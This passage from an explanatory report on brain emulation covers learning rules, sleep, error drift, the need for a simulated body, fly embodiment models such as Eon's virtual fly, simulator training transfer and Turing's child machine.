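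Real synapses follow this formula only loosely. The change in strength also depends on how fast the neurons fire and where on the dendrite the synapse sits, and at some synapses the signs are reversed. The classic experiments also bathed the cells in more calcium than a living brain contains. In 2020, Yanis Inglebert and colleagues repeated the pairings in slices of rat hippocampus at more natural calcium levels. At the two lowest levels, pairs of single spikes produced no change. The familiar rule returned only when the receiving neuron fired in bursts or both cells fired fast enough. In 2017, Katie Bittner and colleagues had found that one prolonged electrical event in the dendrites of a mouse hippocampal neuron can strengthen inputs that were active seconds earlier, which the formula can't reproduce with τ₊ near 17 milliseconds.

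A scan shows w, the result of a lifetime of such changes, but not the rule that produced it. Many combinations of rule and experience could have led to the same strength, so researchers have to measure the rule in living cells, usually by patch clamp, which involves sealing a fine glass pipette onto a neuron. According to Zanichelli and colleagues, such a recording typically lasts minutes or hours before the cell deteriorates. That is long enough to see a synapse strengthen, but not to see whether it stays strong for a week.

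### Signals that tell the brain what to keep

If timing were all that mattered, the brain would store every coincidence. Dopamine and other neuromodulators, chemicals that change how neurons respond to their inputs, help to determine which changes last. Modellers usually represent this with a temporary mark on the synapse, called an eligibility trace. A pairing of spikes leaves a trace e, and the synapse changes only if a neuromodulator signal M arrives before the trace fades:

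Δw = M × e × exp(−delay ÷ τₑ)

Suppose e starts at 0.00555, the value from the worked pairing, with M equal to 1 and τₑ equal to one second. A reward that arrives one second later strengthens the synapse by 0.0020. A reward that arrives after five seconds strengthens it by about 0.00004, which is practically nothing.

In 2014, Sho Yagishita and colleagues found that dendritic spines in slices of mouse brain grew only when dopamine arrived between 0.3 and 2 seconds after the input. An emulation with the wrong time window could still store things, but it would credit the wrong action for a success. An emulation would also need its dopamine-releasing cells to respond properly to rewards and surprises, or the dopamine would arrive at the wrong times.

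Electron microscopy shows very little of this chemistry, and even a small animal has a lot of it. The worm's genome encodes more than 300 neuropeptides, small molecules that neurons release as signals. Zanichelli and colleagues report that researchers have matched 461 peptide-receptor pairs. They also describe an experiment that tested 23,433 pairs of neurons in the worm's head by activating one neuron in each pair and watching the other. Signals often didn't travel as expected from the wiring, because some spread outside the synapses. No simulation of the worm includes neuropeptides yet.

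Expansion microscopy could in principle label the receptors for neuromodulators in a scanned brain, but the scan would not show when these chemicals are released or how long they act. Schons (2025), in *A Guide to Brain Emulation Models*, writes that there is no reliable way to track where neuromodulators are over longer periods.

### How new memories become stable

A newly strengthened synapse tends to return to its old strength within a few hours unless the cell makes proteins to stabilise it. This is why a drug that blocks protein synthesis can disrupt a new memory but not an old one. In 1997 Uwe Frey and Richard Morris showed that synapses on the same cell can share these proteins. Weak stimulation of a slice of rat hippocampus normally strengthens synapses only briefly, but the strengthening lasted if other synapses on the same cells received strong stimulation at around the same time.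 Frey and Morris proposed that weak stimulation leaves a tag on the synapse, while strong stimulation makes the cell produce proteins that any tagged synapse can use.

A model of how new memories form needs at least two more slow variables, a tag for each synapse and a supply of proteins for each cell. An ordinary scan records neither, so it could show two large synapses of the same size without revealing that the cell had already stabilised one and that the other would have shrunk within hours. If the emulation treats both as permanent, it will keep trivial details from the last hours before the scan, but if it treats both as temporary, it will start to lose old knowledge. To measure these variables, researchers have to follow living synapses for many hours while interfering with protein production.

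Consolidation also involves whole regions of the brain, and much of it happens during sleep. Cells in the hippocampus replay, at high speed, sequences in which they fired while the animal was awake. In a study published in 2009, Gabrielle Girardeau and colleagues tested whether this replay matters for memory by training rats in a maze and then electrically interrupting the short bursts of activity that accompany it. These rats learned the maze more slowly than rats that received the same stimulation at other moments.

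Synapses also change size during sleep. In 2017 Luisa de Vivo and colleagues published measurements of 6,920 synapses in mouse cortex. The area of contact was on average about 18% smaller after sleep than after a period awake, though the largest synapses mostly did not shrink. Bartol and colleagues found that synapses with the same history differed in size by only 8.3%. The two figures describe different measures of size, but they suggest that the time of day of a scan could matter more than the precision of the microscope. Because synapses don't all shrink by the same proportion, a single correction would not be enough, and engineers would need to know which synapses shrink and why.

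An emulation would therefore probably need to sleep, which would also limit how fast it could learn. Its engineers could leave sleep out only if they understood what sleep does for memory well enough to achieve the same effect another way.

### Growth and pruning

Over days to years, the brain also changes which neurons are connected. A model with a permanent wiring diagram leaves out these changes. Motor training, for example, causes new spines to appear in a mouse's cortex within about an hour. Most soon disappear, but a few last for months. If the human brain's connections turned over at 5% a day, the upper figure for spines in rodent motor cortex, an emulation would have to delete and create about five trillion connections every subjective day. The real figure is probably lower because turnover varies between regions, but nobody has measured it across a human brain.

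A scan is more useful here than for the faster processes, because it shows every place where an axon passes close enough to a dendrite for a new synapse to form, though not which of these places will get one. Genetically identical worms have much the same physical contacts between neurons, yet as many as 40 to 50% of their synaptic connections can differ, according to Zanichelli and colleagues. They also say that researchers only partly understand the molecules that guide where synapses form.

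Scanning destroys the brain, so researchers can't learn the rule by scanning the same brain twice, a month apart. They can watch the same spines in a living mouse for months through a window in the skull, but only in a small patch near the surface. The longest recordings of neural activity in any species that Zanichelli and colleagues studied are still shorter than the animal's lifespan by a factor of at least 100 to 1,000.

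### How today's models score

Zanichelli and colleagues rate brain models from 0 to 3 on ten dimensions, including plasticity. In Schons's version of the plasticity scale, connections are fixed at the lowest level, change over the short term at the second, and change over the medium term at the third. The top level requires "full growth and pruning of neural connections". A separate scale for neuromodulators runs from none to several interacting systems with feedback. An emulation that learned as a person does would need to score high on both scales.

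The report sensibly scores "learning horizon" separately from plasticity, because a model can have one without the other. A model might include a detailed rule for strengthening synapses even though nobody has run it for more than a few seconds to see whether it retains memories.

*State of Brain Emulation 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) does not require plasticity in its weakest category, the minimal brain emulation, so a copy with fixed synapses could qualify. A minimal emulation must cover approximately all neurons, follow an accurate connectome, model the diversity of cell types, use at least point neurons (the simplest kind of model cell) and run on the timescale of spikes. Schons's stricter working definition, "biologically faithful" emulation, does require complete growth and pruning. What it means to announce the first emulation of an animal therefore depends on which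 definition is in use.

No existing model scores highly on every dimension, and Zanichelli and colleagues found that some dimensions are missing from all of them. *State of Brain Emulation 2025 at a glance* (2025), from the State of Brain Emulation Report, compares twelve well-known simulations and finds them strong on connectivity but weak on checks against behaviour. It lists plasticity under exploratory technology, among projects that would cost at least $10 million.

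OpenWorm, a community project that began in 2011, has produced a simulated C. elegans worm that can crawl, but learning remains a future goal. BAAIWorm, a 2024 model of the same animal, simulates 136 neurons and zigzags towards a chemical. Its modellers used an optimisation program to adjust the synapses until the model's activity resembled recordings from real worms. People often call this learning or training, but it takes place outside the simulated animal's life. The fly vision model was also adjusted from outside, when modellers trained it on a visual task. To learn to avoid a bad smell, a simulated worm would need rules of its own that change its nervous system as it crawls.

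Some models change their own synapses as they run. According to Neuroscience News' *3D Brain Models Unlock New Insights Into Memory and Connectivity*, researchers have built detailed models of the hippocampus and sensory cortex that include synaptic plasticity. The researchers offer them as tools for making predictions that experiments can test later. The models are not copies of an individual's wiring, and Schons points out that modellers of rodent brains still have to make assumptions about the connections.

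The fruit fly offers a better chance to combine a real connectome with learning. Flies use a brain region called the mushroom body to learn which smells predict food or danger. When a dopamine signal coincides with a smell, it weakens the synapses between the cells that respond to that smell and certain output neurons, which changes how the fly reacts to the smell. Modellers have already applied a learning rule of this kind to the mapped wiring of the larva's mushroom body. They could do so because decades of experiments had shown what the circuit is for, which cells carry the dopamine signal and which synapses change.

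### Copying the parts or understanding them

The main dispute about learning rules is whether researchers must understand what a brain's circuits do, and how, to emulate it. Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who writes about neuroscience, argues that nobody will emulate a brain without reverse-engineering it in this way. He attributes the opposing view to Robin Hanson and David Dalrymple, among others, but says he may be misreading them. That view is close to the hypothesis in Sandberg and Bostrom's roadmap that researchers who have measured the parts and mapped the connections can run the emulation without understanding it. Both sides want a human connectome first and disagree only about what comes after it.

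Byrnes gives the example of an animal that eats something new, feels sick a few hours later, and then avoids that food. Adaikkan and Rosenblum (2015) found evidence for a mechanism in the insular cortex. A new taste starts two chemical processes in the neurons there within 15 to 30 minutes. One lasts until about three hours after the taste and the other until about eight, so a later signal of nausea can still act on the same cells. A researcher who tested these neurons for a few seconds at a time would get inconsistent results and would not know that a meal five hours earlier had caused them.

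Byrnes expects many cases like this. Some receptors set off chains of reactions inside the cell that can alter almost anything about it, including its plasticity rules, over almost any length of time. He thinks synapses store most of what people learn, but that changes in gene activity matter too much for a model to safely leave out. The brain may also have about as many odd kinds of component to describe as circuits to understand, in which case copying the components would save no work.

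He also argues that modellers who don't know what a circuit is supposed to do can't tell a good model of it from a bad one, or work out what is missing. Some neurons in the hypothalamus, for example, release oxytocin in pulses during breastfeeding. Researchers took decades to build a model from single-cell properties that reproduced these pulses, even though they knew exactly what behaviour they were looking for and could reach the cells unusually easily.

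The copying side can fairly reply to the taste example that if a neuron's behaviour depends on the last eight hours, researchers can test it for longer than eight hours. They don't need to know what the mechanism is for, and they only have to do the work once for each type of cell, since every emulation can use the results. This approach has already worked for spike-timing-dependent plasticity, which Bi and Poo found by making cells in a dish fire at different intervals, without knowing what those cells would have done in a rat.

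The list of plasticity rules to test could be very long. A 2023 atlas divided the cells of the human brain into more than 3,000 types. A plasticity rule can depend on both the sending and the receiving cell, which gives about ten million possible pairs. Most of those pairs never connect, and many that do probably share a rule. Even so, researchers have to choose which pairs to test, which neuromodulators to add and how long to wait. The experiments with natural calcium levels show that even a careful measurement can easily give the wrong rule if it is made under the wrong conditions.

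The evidence on learning rules so far favours a limited form of Byrnes's view. The rules researchers know best are mostly ones where they also know what the animal learns with them, as in the mushroom body. They used that knowledge to decide what to measure and how to check the result. Engineers who understood the learning machinery well might still be able to copy stored knowledge, such as a lawyer's knowledge of contract law, without understanding how the cortex represents it. Nobody has shown that copying alone must fail. Modellers' failure to run the worm from its wiring diagram is only weak evidence that it must, because they have always lacked most of the measurements that the copying view calls for. Byrnes says that he doesn't know the worm work well, and that Dalrymple, who took part in it, remains hopeful.

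### How small errors add up

An error in a learning rule recurs every time the emulation applies the rule, while a scanning error enters a synapse only once. If the scan records a synapse's strength as 1.05 when the true value was 1.00, the emulation starts with that synapse 5% too strong, but the error need not grow if the learning rules are correct.

Go back to the synapse in the worked example, and suppose that its two neurons each fire about once a second, at random and independently of each other. There is nothing for the synapse to learn, so on average its strength should stay the same. The average drift per second is the product of the two firing rates, r₁ and r₂, and the difference between the strengthening and weakening effects:

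drift = r₁ × r₂ × (a₊τ₊ − a₋τ₋)

With the values above and the times in seconds, the drift is 0.010 × 0.017 − 0.005 × 0.034, which is exactly zero. Suppose the engineers measured τ₊ as 18 milliseconds when the true value was 17. The drift becomes 0.00001 per second, and after one subjective day (86,400 seconds) the synapse has gone from 1.00 to about 1.86.

Real synapses would drift far more slowly, because most pairings of spikes in a living brain probably cause no lasting change. If only one pairing in a thousand did cause one, the same one-millisecond error would add about 0.3 to the synapse's strength in a subjective year. After ten years, the synapse would be more than four times as strong as it should be.

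The direction of the error matters as much as its size. Random errors of 0.1% a day would mostly cancel out, growing with the square root of time to typically about 6% after ten years. Errors of 0.1% a day in a constant direction would add up to 365% over the same period. A wrong constant in a learning rule tends to produce errors in a constant direction, because it pushes every synapse that follows the rule the same way each day.

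The brain limits such drift, which is the best reason to think an emulation could tolerate an imperfect learning rule. When a neuron fires too much for a day or two, it weakens all its inputs together, and when it fires too little, it strengthens them. If this process removes 5% of any deviation each day, an error that adds 0.1% a day will level off at a deviation of about 2%, because the daily correction then equals the daily error. A model that included this correction, with roughly the right values, could run for years with learning rules that would otherwise ruin it.

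This correction restores a neuron's overall activity, but not particular memories. If each new experience changes the synapses slightly too much, new learning will overwrite old learning faster than it should, even if every neuron fires at a normal rate. The emulated lawyer might seem well for months while slowly forgetting the cases it studied at university. Its mistakes would also affect what it learned next. If it gave recent cases slightly too much weight, it would advise clients differently and then learn from their different responses.

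Nobody has measured how quickly a faulty learning rule would damage an emulation, since no emulation has run for long enough. The closest data concern neural activity over a few seconds. Zanichelli and colleagues describe neural networks that Simeon and colleagues trained on recordings from 284 worms. The networks could predict the worms' activity at most about 20 seconds ahead. Predicting 180 time steps, or about two minutes, would require recordings from roughly 8,400 worms. The networks received no sensory input, so some of their errors came from missing information. An emulation also faces an easier test than matching a brain moment by moment. A lawyer who lived through the same year twice would not have the same thoughts at the same times, but would still be a competent lawyer at the end of both.

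Engineers could save the emulation every night and restore an earlier version if its work got worse. But restoring it would erase everything the emulation had learned since that save, and if it went through the year again with the same faulty learning rule, it would probably go wrong in much the same way. The engineers would have to find and correct the error, then run the emulation for another subjective year to see whether the correction had worked.

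## Whether an emulated brain needs a body and a world

Learning rules act on neural activity, and in a living person much of that activity begins with light on the retina, sound in the ear or pressure on the skin. An emulation has no eyes, ears or skin unless its engineers supply them.

People who say that an emulation needs a body can mean different things, which call for different amounts of engineering. Some mean that a brain deteriorates without input, which a stream of sights and sounds might be enough to prevent. Others mean that a brain learns properly only from the results of its own actions, so an emulation would also need some way to act. Still others mean that a brain's skills are fitted to the one body it grew up in, so an emulation might need a close copy of that body.

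### From the world to the brain and back

Suppose the emulated lawyer reaches for a cup on a simulated desk. A physics program keeps track of the cup, the desk and the light in the room. A model of the eyes turns that light into spikes in the optic nerves. The brain model takes in those spikes, simulates the next moment of brain activity and produces spikes in the cells that drive the muscles. A model of the arm turns these into force and movement. The moving hand changes what the eyes see, and when the fingers touch the cup, a model of the skin sends new spikes to the brain.

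In Sandberg and Bostrom's notation, the brain receives inputs I and produces outputs O. If B is the state of the body and its surroundings, two more rules close the loop:

B(t+1) = h(B(t), O(t))

I(t+1) = s(B(t+1))

Here h represents the physics of the body and the world, and s represents how the senses work. What the brain perceives therefore depends on what it has just done. A recording of somebody else's day could not replace this loop, because the lawyer's movements would have no effect on the cup in the recording.

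Sandberg and Bostrom divide the software in the same way, into a brain emulator, a body simulator and an environment simulator. They also describe a version with a robot body, or a biological body fitted with nerve interfaces, where the computer can be outside the body. A simulated world can slow down to match a slow emulation, but an emulation that controls a robot has to run in real time. Zanichelli and colleagues write that researchers do not yet routinely connect their brain models to interactive environments.

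### How good the body has to be

The 2008 roadmap distinguishes an "adequate" body, which gives the emulation enough of the right kind of information to function and act, from a convincing one, which feels nearly or wholly like the original. The same distinction applies to the environment, and Sandberg and Bostrom think game engines were already adequate for testing in 2008. They expect a human mind to need a convincing world only for its long-term well-being, since it might find a merely adequate one confining.

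Vision takes the most computing power to simulate. One estimate in the roadmap is that fully realistic images at 30 frames a second would require 518 to 1,037 teraflops (a teraflop is a trillion calculations per second). Sandberg and Bostrom think this is too high, because the eye needs fine detail only at the centre of its gaze. Simulating every vibration of the air in a room two metres across would take up to 16 teraflops, but methods that need less computation sound much the same. Touch needs frequent updates, perhaps a thousand a second, for a surface to feel real. Balance takes almost no computation, and the body model already includes the positions of the limbs. The roadmap's total for all the senses is several hundred teraflops, which a modest cluster of today's graphics processors can supply.

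People also tolerate crude surroundings well. In one experiment the roadmap cites, people failed to notice objects changing length by 20% when they were not paying direct attention, but by only 3% when they were.

The body's chemistry is harder to judge. Sandberg and Bostrom put the number of small molecules in human metabolism at roughly 2,000 to 2,500 and note that a computer could track them easily, since their levels mostly change over seconds or longer. They suggest that simple models of nutrients and hormones would give a realistic response to hunger and eating. For an emulation that has to learn, though, the main difficulty is probably the chemistry's effect on memory, not the amount of computation. Stress hormones and the daily cycle of sleepiness affect what people remember. Engineers could hold blood sugar constant and leave out hunger, but if they held every hormone constant, they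 might unknowingly change how well the lawyer learns, which drawing a cup badly would not do.

Another difficult part is the spinal cord, which a scan of the brain alone would miss. It contains reflex circuits and some learned control of movement. Sandberg and Bostrom suggest attaching a generic spinal cord and letting the brain adapt to it, but warn that this could take subjective months, during which the simulated body would be essentially paralysed. Scanning the person's own cord as well would avoid much of this, and would add a negligible amount of work because the cord has only about 13.5 million neurons. Evidence from flies also suggests that the cord should be included. According to *A complete map of a fruit fly's nervous system*, the joint map of the fly's brain and nerve cord published in 2026 indicates that local circuits govern most movement, rather than detailed signals from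 the brain.

### What happens to a brain without input

In the early 1950s, psychologists at McGill University paid students $20 a day to lie on a bed in a small cubicle. Goggles let through only blurred light, gloves and cardboard cuffs limited touch, and a steady hum covered other sounds. Many students began to see things. Time's contemporary report *Twilight of the Brain* describes one who saw giant false teeth floating down a river on a raft. Some students stayed six days and others quit after one. The hallucinations stopped when they left, but for hours, and sometimes a whole day, they had headaches, could not study and wrote badly.

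Later experiments found other effects. *Psychological factors in exceptional, extreme and torturous environments* reports that people became more suggestible after up to seven days without sight, sound and touch. Such suggestibility would be a serious fault in an emulated lawyer. Sandberg and Bostrom cite a 1966 study for the claim that sensory deprivation harms thinking and perception within a few days.

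Some of this may have come from what the volunteers expected. In 1964 Martin Orne and Karl Scheibe put people in a room for four hours without any sensory deprivation. Half of them first signed a release form and were shown an emergency alarm button. This group reported more strange experiences and did worse on several tests than the others. But expectation probably doesn't explain everything. Daniel, Lovatt and Mason (2014), in *Psychotic-Like Experiences and Their Cognitive Appraisal Under Short-Term Sensory Deprivation*, tested 36 adults, half of them prone to hallucinations, in a secluded office and again without light or sound. In both groups, distorted perceptions rose slightly in the office and further without light or sound.

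An emulation without a body would be more deprived than the McGill students, who could still feel the bed, their breathing and their hunger. The cells of a living retina keep firing even in total darkness, so an optic nerve that carries no spikes is more like a cut nerve than the nerve of someone in a dark room. As the last section described, neurons that fire too little for a day or two strengthen all their inputs, so an emulation with working plasticity might start to amplify noise and then learn from it.

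*Sensory Deprivation and the Brain*, a 2026 review, links reduced stimulation to a rapid decline in thinking, probably through reduced plasticity and activity. Some of its evidence comes from people with damaged senses and people in prisons, hospitals and polar stations, whose lives differ from other people's in many ways besides sensory input.

These studies support the claim that a working brain needs varied input, but they don't show that it needs a realistic body. The harm took hours or days to appear and mostly wore off soon afterwards. Engineers could therefore test an emulation briefly with very little input. They could also pause it when they had no input to give it, since a lack of input can't affect a program that isn't running.

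### Learning from one's own actions

The best-known evidence that learning needs action comes from Richard Held and Alan Hein's 1963 experiment on ten pairs of kittens, most of them raised in darkness until they were eight to twelve weeks old. Held and Hein then put each pair in a small striped drum for three hours a day. One kitten, harnessed to one end of a bar, walked around a central post. The other sat in a gondola at the opposite end, so the first kitten's walking carried it around. Both saw much the same moving stripes, but only the walking kitten caused the movement.

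When an experimenter lowered the kittens towards a table, the active ones, which had walked, stretched out their paws in time to meet the edge, but their passive partners did not. Held and Hein also put the kittens on a narrow bridge with a shallow drop on one side and an apparently deep one on the other. The active kittens stepped down on the shallow side every time, while the passive ones chose the two sides about equally often. Seeing the world move had not been enough to teach the passive kittens to guide their bodies by sight.

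However, the passive kittens behaved normally after two days of walking freely in a lit room. Their deficit may also have come from inattention, since a kitten carried past the same stripes for hours has little reason to look at them. Richard Walk and colleagues later found that kittens that could not walk around, but had something interesting to watch, also developed depth perception.

The experiment concerns young animals learning to use their eyes, so it bears more directly on an untrained emulation than on an adult scan. But Held and Hein found a similar result in adults in 1958, when they had people look at one of their hands through a prism that shifted the view sideways. People who moved the hand themselves soon corrected their aim, while those whose arm the experimenter moved did not, although they saw the same thing. Other researchers later got some correction without self-produced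 movement by giving people other information about their errors, so acting seems to be a very good source of such information but not the only one.

This does not apply to everything a person learns. Children with spinal muscular atrophy, a muscle-wasting disease, may never walk, yet their intelligence is usually normal. Adults learn a great deal by reading and listening, though they still act when they choose where to look, reread a hard paragraph or ask questions. An emulated lawyer that could turn pages and question a client through a keyboard would have a similar loop of action and feedback, which would probably be enough for learning new statutes.

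### Moving into a different body

People who lose limbs, sight or hearing remember their lives as well as before. Sandberg and Bostrom similarly note that patients with spinal injuries keep their identity. This is strong evidence that factual knowledge, such as knowledge of contract law, does not depend on particular limbs or senses. It is weaker evidence that someone could go straight back to work in a new body, since a surgeon who loses a hand may remember every operation but be unable to perform one.

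People adapt easily to small changes in how a limb moves. In 1994 Reza Shadmehr and Ferdinando Mussa-Ivaldi asked people to reach for targets while holding the handle of a robot arm that pushed their hand off course, with more force the faster the hand moved. The reaches curved badly at first but were nearly straight again after several hundred attempts. When the experimenters switched the force off, the reaches curved the other way. The brain had evidently learned to predict the push and cancel it, rather than just stiffening the arm. If a simulated arm is slightly heavier than the original, an emulation with working plasticity should get used to it in an hour or so of subjective time.

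Larger changes take longer. Ian Waterman lost all sense of touch and limb position below the neck after an illness at 19, though his muscles still worked. At first he could not sit up. Over many months he learned to walk again by watching his limbs and planning each movement, and he still depended on sight to walk. An emulation could be in much the same situation if its body model sent no signals about limb position.

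Cochlear implants show how the brain copes with crude input. A healthy inner ear has about 3,500 sensory cells that pass sound on to the brain, and most implants replace them with 12 to 22 electrodes. Adults who lost their hearing after learning to speak often find the sound unintelligible or robotic at first. Most improve over three to six months, and many come to recognise at least half of single words in quiet without lip-reading. Adults who were born deaf and never learned a spoken language usually gain much less. Existing knowledge evidently helps the brain make sense of a strange signal, which favours an emulation scanned from an adult brain over an untrained one.

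A 1999 experiment by Stuart Rosen and colleagues comes closer to a wiring mistake in a simulated ear. They processed speech to sound as it might through an implant whose electrodes did not reach far enough into the inner ear, so that every frequency arrived in the wrong place. Before training, listeners with normal hearing understood 64% of the words in sentences when they heard processed speech without the shift, but only about 1% with it. After nine 20-minute training sessions, they understood 30% of the words in shifted speech, recovering nearly half of the loss.

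But people don't always adapt to a substitute. Elaine Biddiss and Tom Chau's 2007 review of 25 years of research found that about a quarter of adults stopped using their artificial arms. This was partly because the arms were uncomfortable and heavy, problems a simulated arm would not have. Artificial arms also give very little sensory feedback, as would a crude simulated hand. Animals do better with a reduced version of their own body. Abe, Zhang and colleagues report in *Deep reinforcement learning to mimic neuromechanical control* that most walking animals can still control their movements after losing a limb.

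An emulation that does only desk work might not need most of a simulated body. In 2024 Nicholas Card and colleagues described a man with motor neurone disease who had lost intelligible speech. They placed 256 electrodes in the part of his brain that controls the mouth, and software turned the signals from his attempts to speak into text. Over more than eight months, it got about 97.5% of the words right. Engineers could read every neuron in an emulation, not just those near 256 electrodes, so they should be able to get words out of it without simulating a tongue. However, part of the accuracy came from a language model that guessed likely sentences, and such software can make a confused signal look clearer than it is.

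The human cases suggest that an adult scan would need between an hour and several months of subjective practice in a generic body. This would add time, but little compared with fifteen years of schooling. The practice also depends on plasticity that no existing brain model fully has. The one-body claim is strongest for occupations such as surgery or music, where the skill is largely manual.

### A fly brain that moves a body

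The most complete attempts so far to close the loop between brain, body and world use the fruit fly. They start from the Berkeley model that links the taste of sugar to the movement of the fly's proboscis. *A Drosophila computational brain model reveals sensorimotor processing* (Shiu, Sterne and colleagues, 2024) describes it as a leaky integrate-and-fire model with 127,400 neurons. Each model neuron rests at −52 millivolts and fires at −45. A spike from a connected neuron raises or lowers its voltage in proportion to the number of synapses between them, and the effect fades within tens of milliseconds.

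The modellers fitted only one number, the size of that push per synapse. They set it at 0.275 millivolts so that strong sugar input would make the motor neuron MN9 fire at about 80% of its maximum. In their equations, a single incoming spike can make a resting neuron fire only if it arrives through roughly 160 synapses at once, so most neurons need several inputs close together in time.

Shiu and colleagues compared 164 of the model's predictions with experiments on real flies, and 91% were correct. That figure slightly overstates how well the model predicts, because it includes a test in which they activated 106 types of neuron one at a time and watched for movement of the proboscis. Only 14 types caused any, so predicting "no movement" every time would have been right in 87% of cases. The model was right in 95% and found 10 of the 14. Shiu and colleagues report an accuracy of 84% without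 this test.

The modellers got better evidence that the wiring matters by shuffling the connection strengths at random. Sugar input activated MN9 in every run with the real strengths, but in only 1 of 100 runs with shuffled ones.

The synapses in this model never change, so the simulated fly cannot learn. The model also lacks hunger, hormones and neuromodulators, and its neurons are silent unless stimulated. Inhibiting a silent neuron has no effect, and Shiu and colleagues suggest this is why the model failed to reproduce the effect of one inhibitory cell type that makes real flies extend the proboscis. The model, which they ran for one second at a time, covers only a few reflexes but simulates them well.

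In March 2026 the San Francisco company Eon Systems released a video of a virtual fly that walked towards food, stopped to clean its antennae and then ate. According to The Decoder, Eon presented this as a complete brain emulation of more than 125,000 neurons that produced several behaviours in a simulated body. The company's technical account, *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026), is much more modest and describes the work as an integration of existing models.

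The system connects Shiu's brain model and the fly vision model described earlier to NeuroMechFly, a published body model with 87 joints. When the virtual fly touches sugar or collects virtual dust, the software activates the matching sensory neurons. The brain model then runs for 15 milliseconds. The software uses the activity of a few output neurons to set the body's speed, turning, grooming or feeding, then simulates the body for the same 15 milliseconds. Eon admits that this interval may be too long for some behaviours. It would also poorly suit a brain that learned from spike timing, since the time constant for strengthening in the last section's example was only 17 milliseconds.

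Separate controllers, rather than the brain model, work out how to move each leg. Engineers had trained these controllers to imitate real flies. Eon compares the brain model's output neurons to a car's steering wheel and pedals. A real fly has over 1,000 neurons that carry signals from the brain to the body. Eon's staff used only a few of them and chose by hand how strongly each should affect the body. They describe the vision model's contribution as somewhat "decorative", and they list plasticity and learning among the things that are largely missing.

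Carboncopies Foundation's *No, a Fruit Fly has not been uploaded* argues that such a body can hide the failures of the brain attached to it. If the controllers can already produce walking and grooming, a badly timed or even random signal may still result in fly-like behavior. The foundation, which promotes brain emulation and so has no obvious reason to belittle it, also says the flickering brain in the video showed activity from the vision model, not from the model that was steering. It wants tests that compare activity inside the model with activity in living flies.

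Bing Wen Brunton, a biologist at the University of Washington, and her team attached the wiring of the nematode worm, which has no legs, to a virtual fly. They then used reinforcement learning, in which software improves by trial and error, to train a network that translated the worm's neural activity into leg movements, and the fly walked. According to The Transmitter's *‘Digital sphinx’ raises questions about connectome models*, the neuroscientist Srinivas Turaga thinks any random network connected to the fly body in Eon's way might make it walk too. Eon's Philip Shiu, who also led the 2024 study, partly agreed and said that "digital twin" or "embodied model" might be a better name.

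The worm demonstration differs somewhat from Eon's method. The Transmitter writes that Eon also used reinforcement learning to join the parts, but Eon describes hand-set connections and controllers trained by imitation. Reviewers of *The digital sphinx* at the journal eLife supported its warning but wanted better control experiments, such as replacing the worm's wiring with a random network. One noted that worms crawl by bending rhythmically, so the training may have used a real rhythm.

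The same caution applies to *Whole-Brain Connectomic Graph Model Enables Whole-Body Locomotion Control in Fruit Fly* (Jin, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), which used the fly's wiring as the layout of a controller and trained it by reinforcement learning to move a simulated body. The controller performed stably on a range of movement tasks. But the training adjusts the controller from outside to suit the task, so success does not show that a fly's own brain would have produced the same movements.

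Eon could answer much of the criticism by repeating Shiu's shuffling test with the body attached. If the fly still found the food with its connections scrambled, the specific wiring would not explain its success. If it failed, the wiring would explain some of the original fly's behavior, at least how it chose what to do next. Neither result would be evidence about learning, because nothing in this fly's brain changes with experience.

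### Whether practice in a simulator carries over

An emulation that learns in a simulated world is useful for real work only if what it learns there still applies outside. In 2002 Neal Seymour and colleagues at Yale published a trial of whether simulator training carries over to surgery. Half of the 16 surgical trainees practised on a simulator until they performed as well as experienced surgeons, and then each of the 16 separated a real patient's gallbladder from the liver. The simulator group made 1.19 errors per operation on average, against 7.38 for the others, and worked 29% faster. The simulator was very crude. It showed no organs, and trainees practised gripping and moving simple geometric shapes and touching targets with an electric instrument.

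A larger Danish trial, which Christian Larsen and colleagues published in 2009, found a similar benefit for a keyhole operation on the fallopian tube. Trainees who had practised on a simulator took a median of 12 minutes, compared with 24 for those who had not. The simulator group's skill scores matched those of surgeons who had done 20 to 50 such operations, while the other trainees scored like surgeons who had done fewer than five.

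Both trials compared simulator practice with ordinary training alone, so they don't show that an hour in the simulator is worth an hour in the operating theatre. Flight instructors have measured that more directly. In 1973 Kingsley Povenmire and Stanley Roscoe reported how many hours in a real aircraft student pilots needed before they passed their final test, depending on how long they had first spent in a ground trainer. Students with no trainer time needed 45.4 hours. Those with 3 hours in the trainer needed 40.3, those with 7 hours needed 38.6, and those with 11 hours needed 37.9. The value of an hour in the trainer is the flying time it saves:

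first 3 hours: (45.4 − 40.3) ÷ 3 = 1.7 hours saved per hour

next 4 hours: (40.3 − 38.6) ÷ 4 ≈ 0.4

last 4 hours: (38.6 − 37.9) ÷ 4 ≈ 0.2

Early practice in the trainer was worth more than the same time in the air, perhaps because students could repeat a manoeuvre without flying back to the starting point. After a few hours, further practice was worth much less, and even the students with the most trainer time needed nearly 38 hours in an aircraft. Modern simulators are far better, and airlines use them for much more of a pilot's training, but pilots can learn in a simulator only what its designers know well enough to put into it.

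All of these trainees also used their own hands and eyes, both in the simulator and afterwards. An emulation that learned surgery with a simulated arm and then worked through a robot would have to get used to the real patient and the new arm at the same time. Legal paperwork doesn't have this problem, because a contract on a simulated screen has the same words as the original. An emulated lawyer could also practise questioning nervous witnesses in simulation, but it would learn how real ones behave only if the simulation already got their behaviour right. Otherwise it would have to practise with people, at their speed.

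## Raising an emulation from an untrained brain

An emulated lawyer can practise in a simulator only if it already knows some law. In the worst of the three outcomes described earlier, a scan preserves only the brain's general design, and somebody has to raise the emulation from infancy. Some researchers would start from infancy even if adult scans worked, because they think a brain is much simpler to model before it has learned anything.

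### A child's mind as the target

The best-known early version of this idea is in Turing's *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950). He wanted a computer that could pass for a person in conversation, and guessed that it would need to store about a billion binary digits. Turing could write around a thousand digits of program a day, so sixty people might finish in fifty years if they discarded none of their work. To speed this up, he suggested that programmers might write only a child's mind and teach it the rest, since an adult mind comes from its state at birth, its education and its other experience. He hoped that the child's brain was like a new notebook, with "rather little mechanism, and lots of blank sheets".

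Turing estimated, as a first approximation, that educating a child machine would take about as much work as educating a human child. He expected the first child machine to be poor, so the experimenter would teach it, see how well it learned, change the design and try again. He worried less about the machine's body, because Helen Keller, who was deaf and blind, had shown that education can succeed as long as teacher and pupil can communicate in both directions. But Keller could see and hear until she was 19 months old, so she is a weaker precedent for a mind that starts with no experience.

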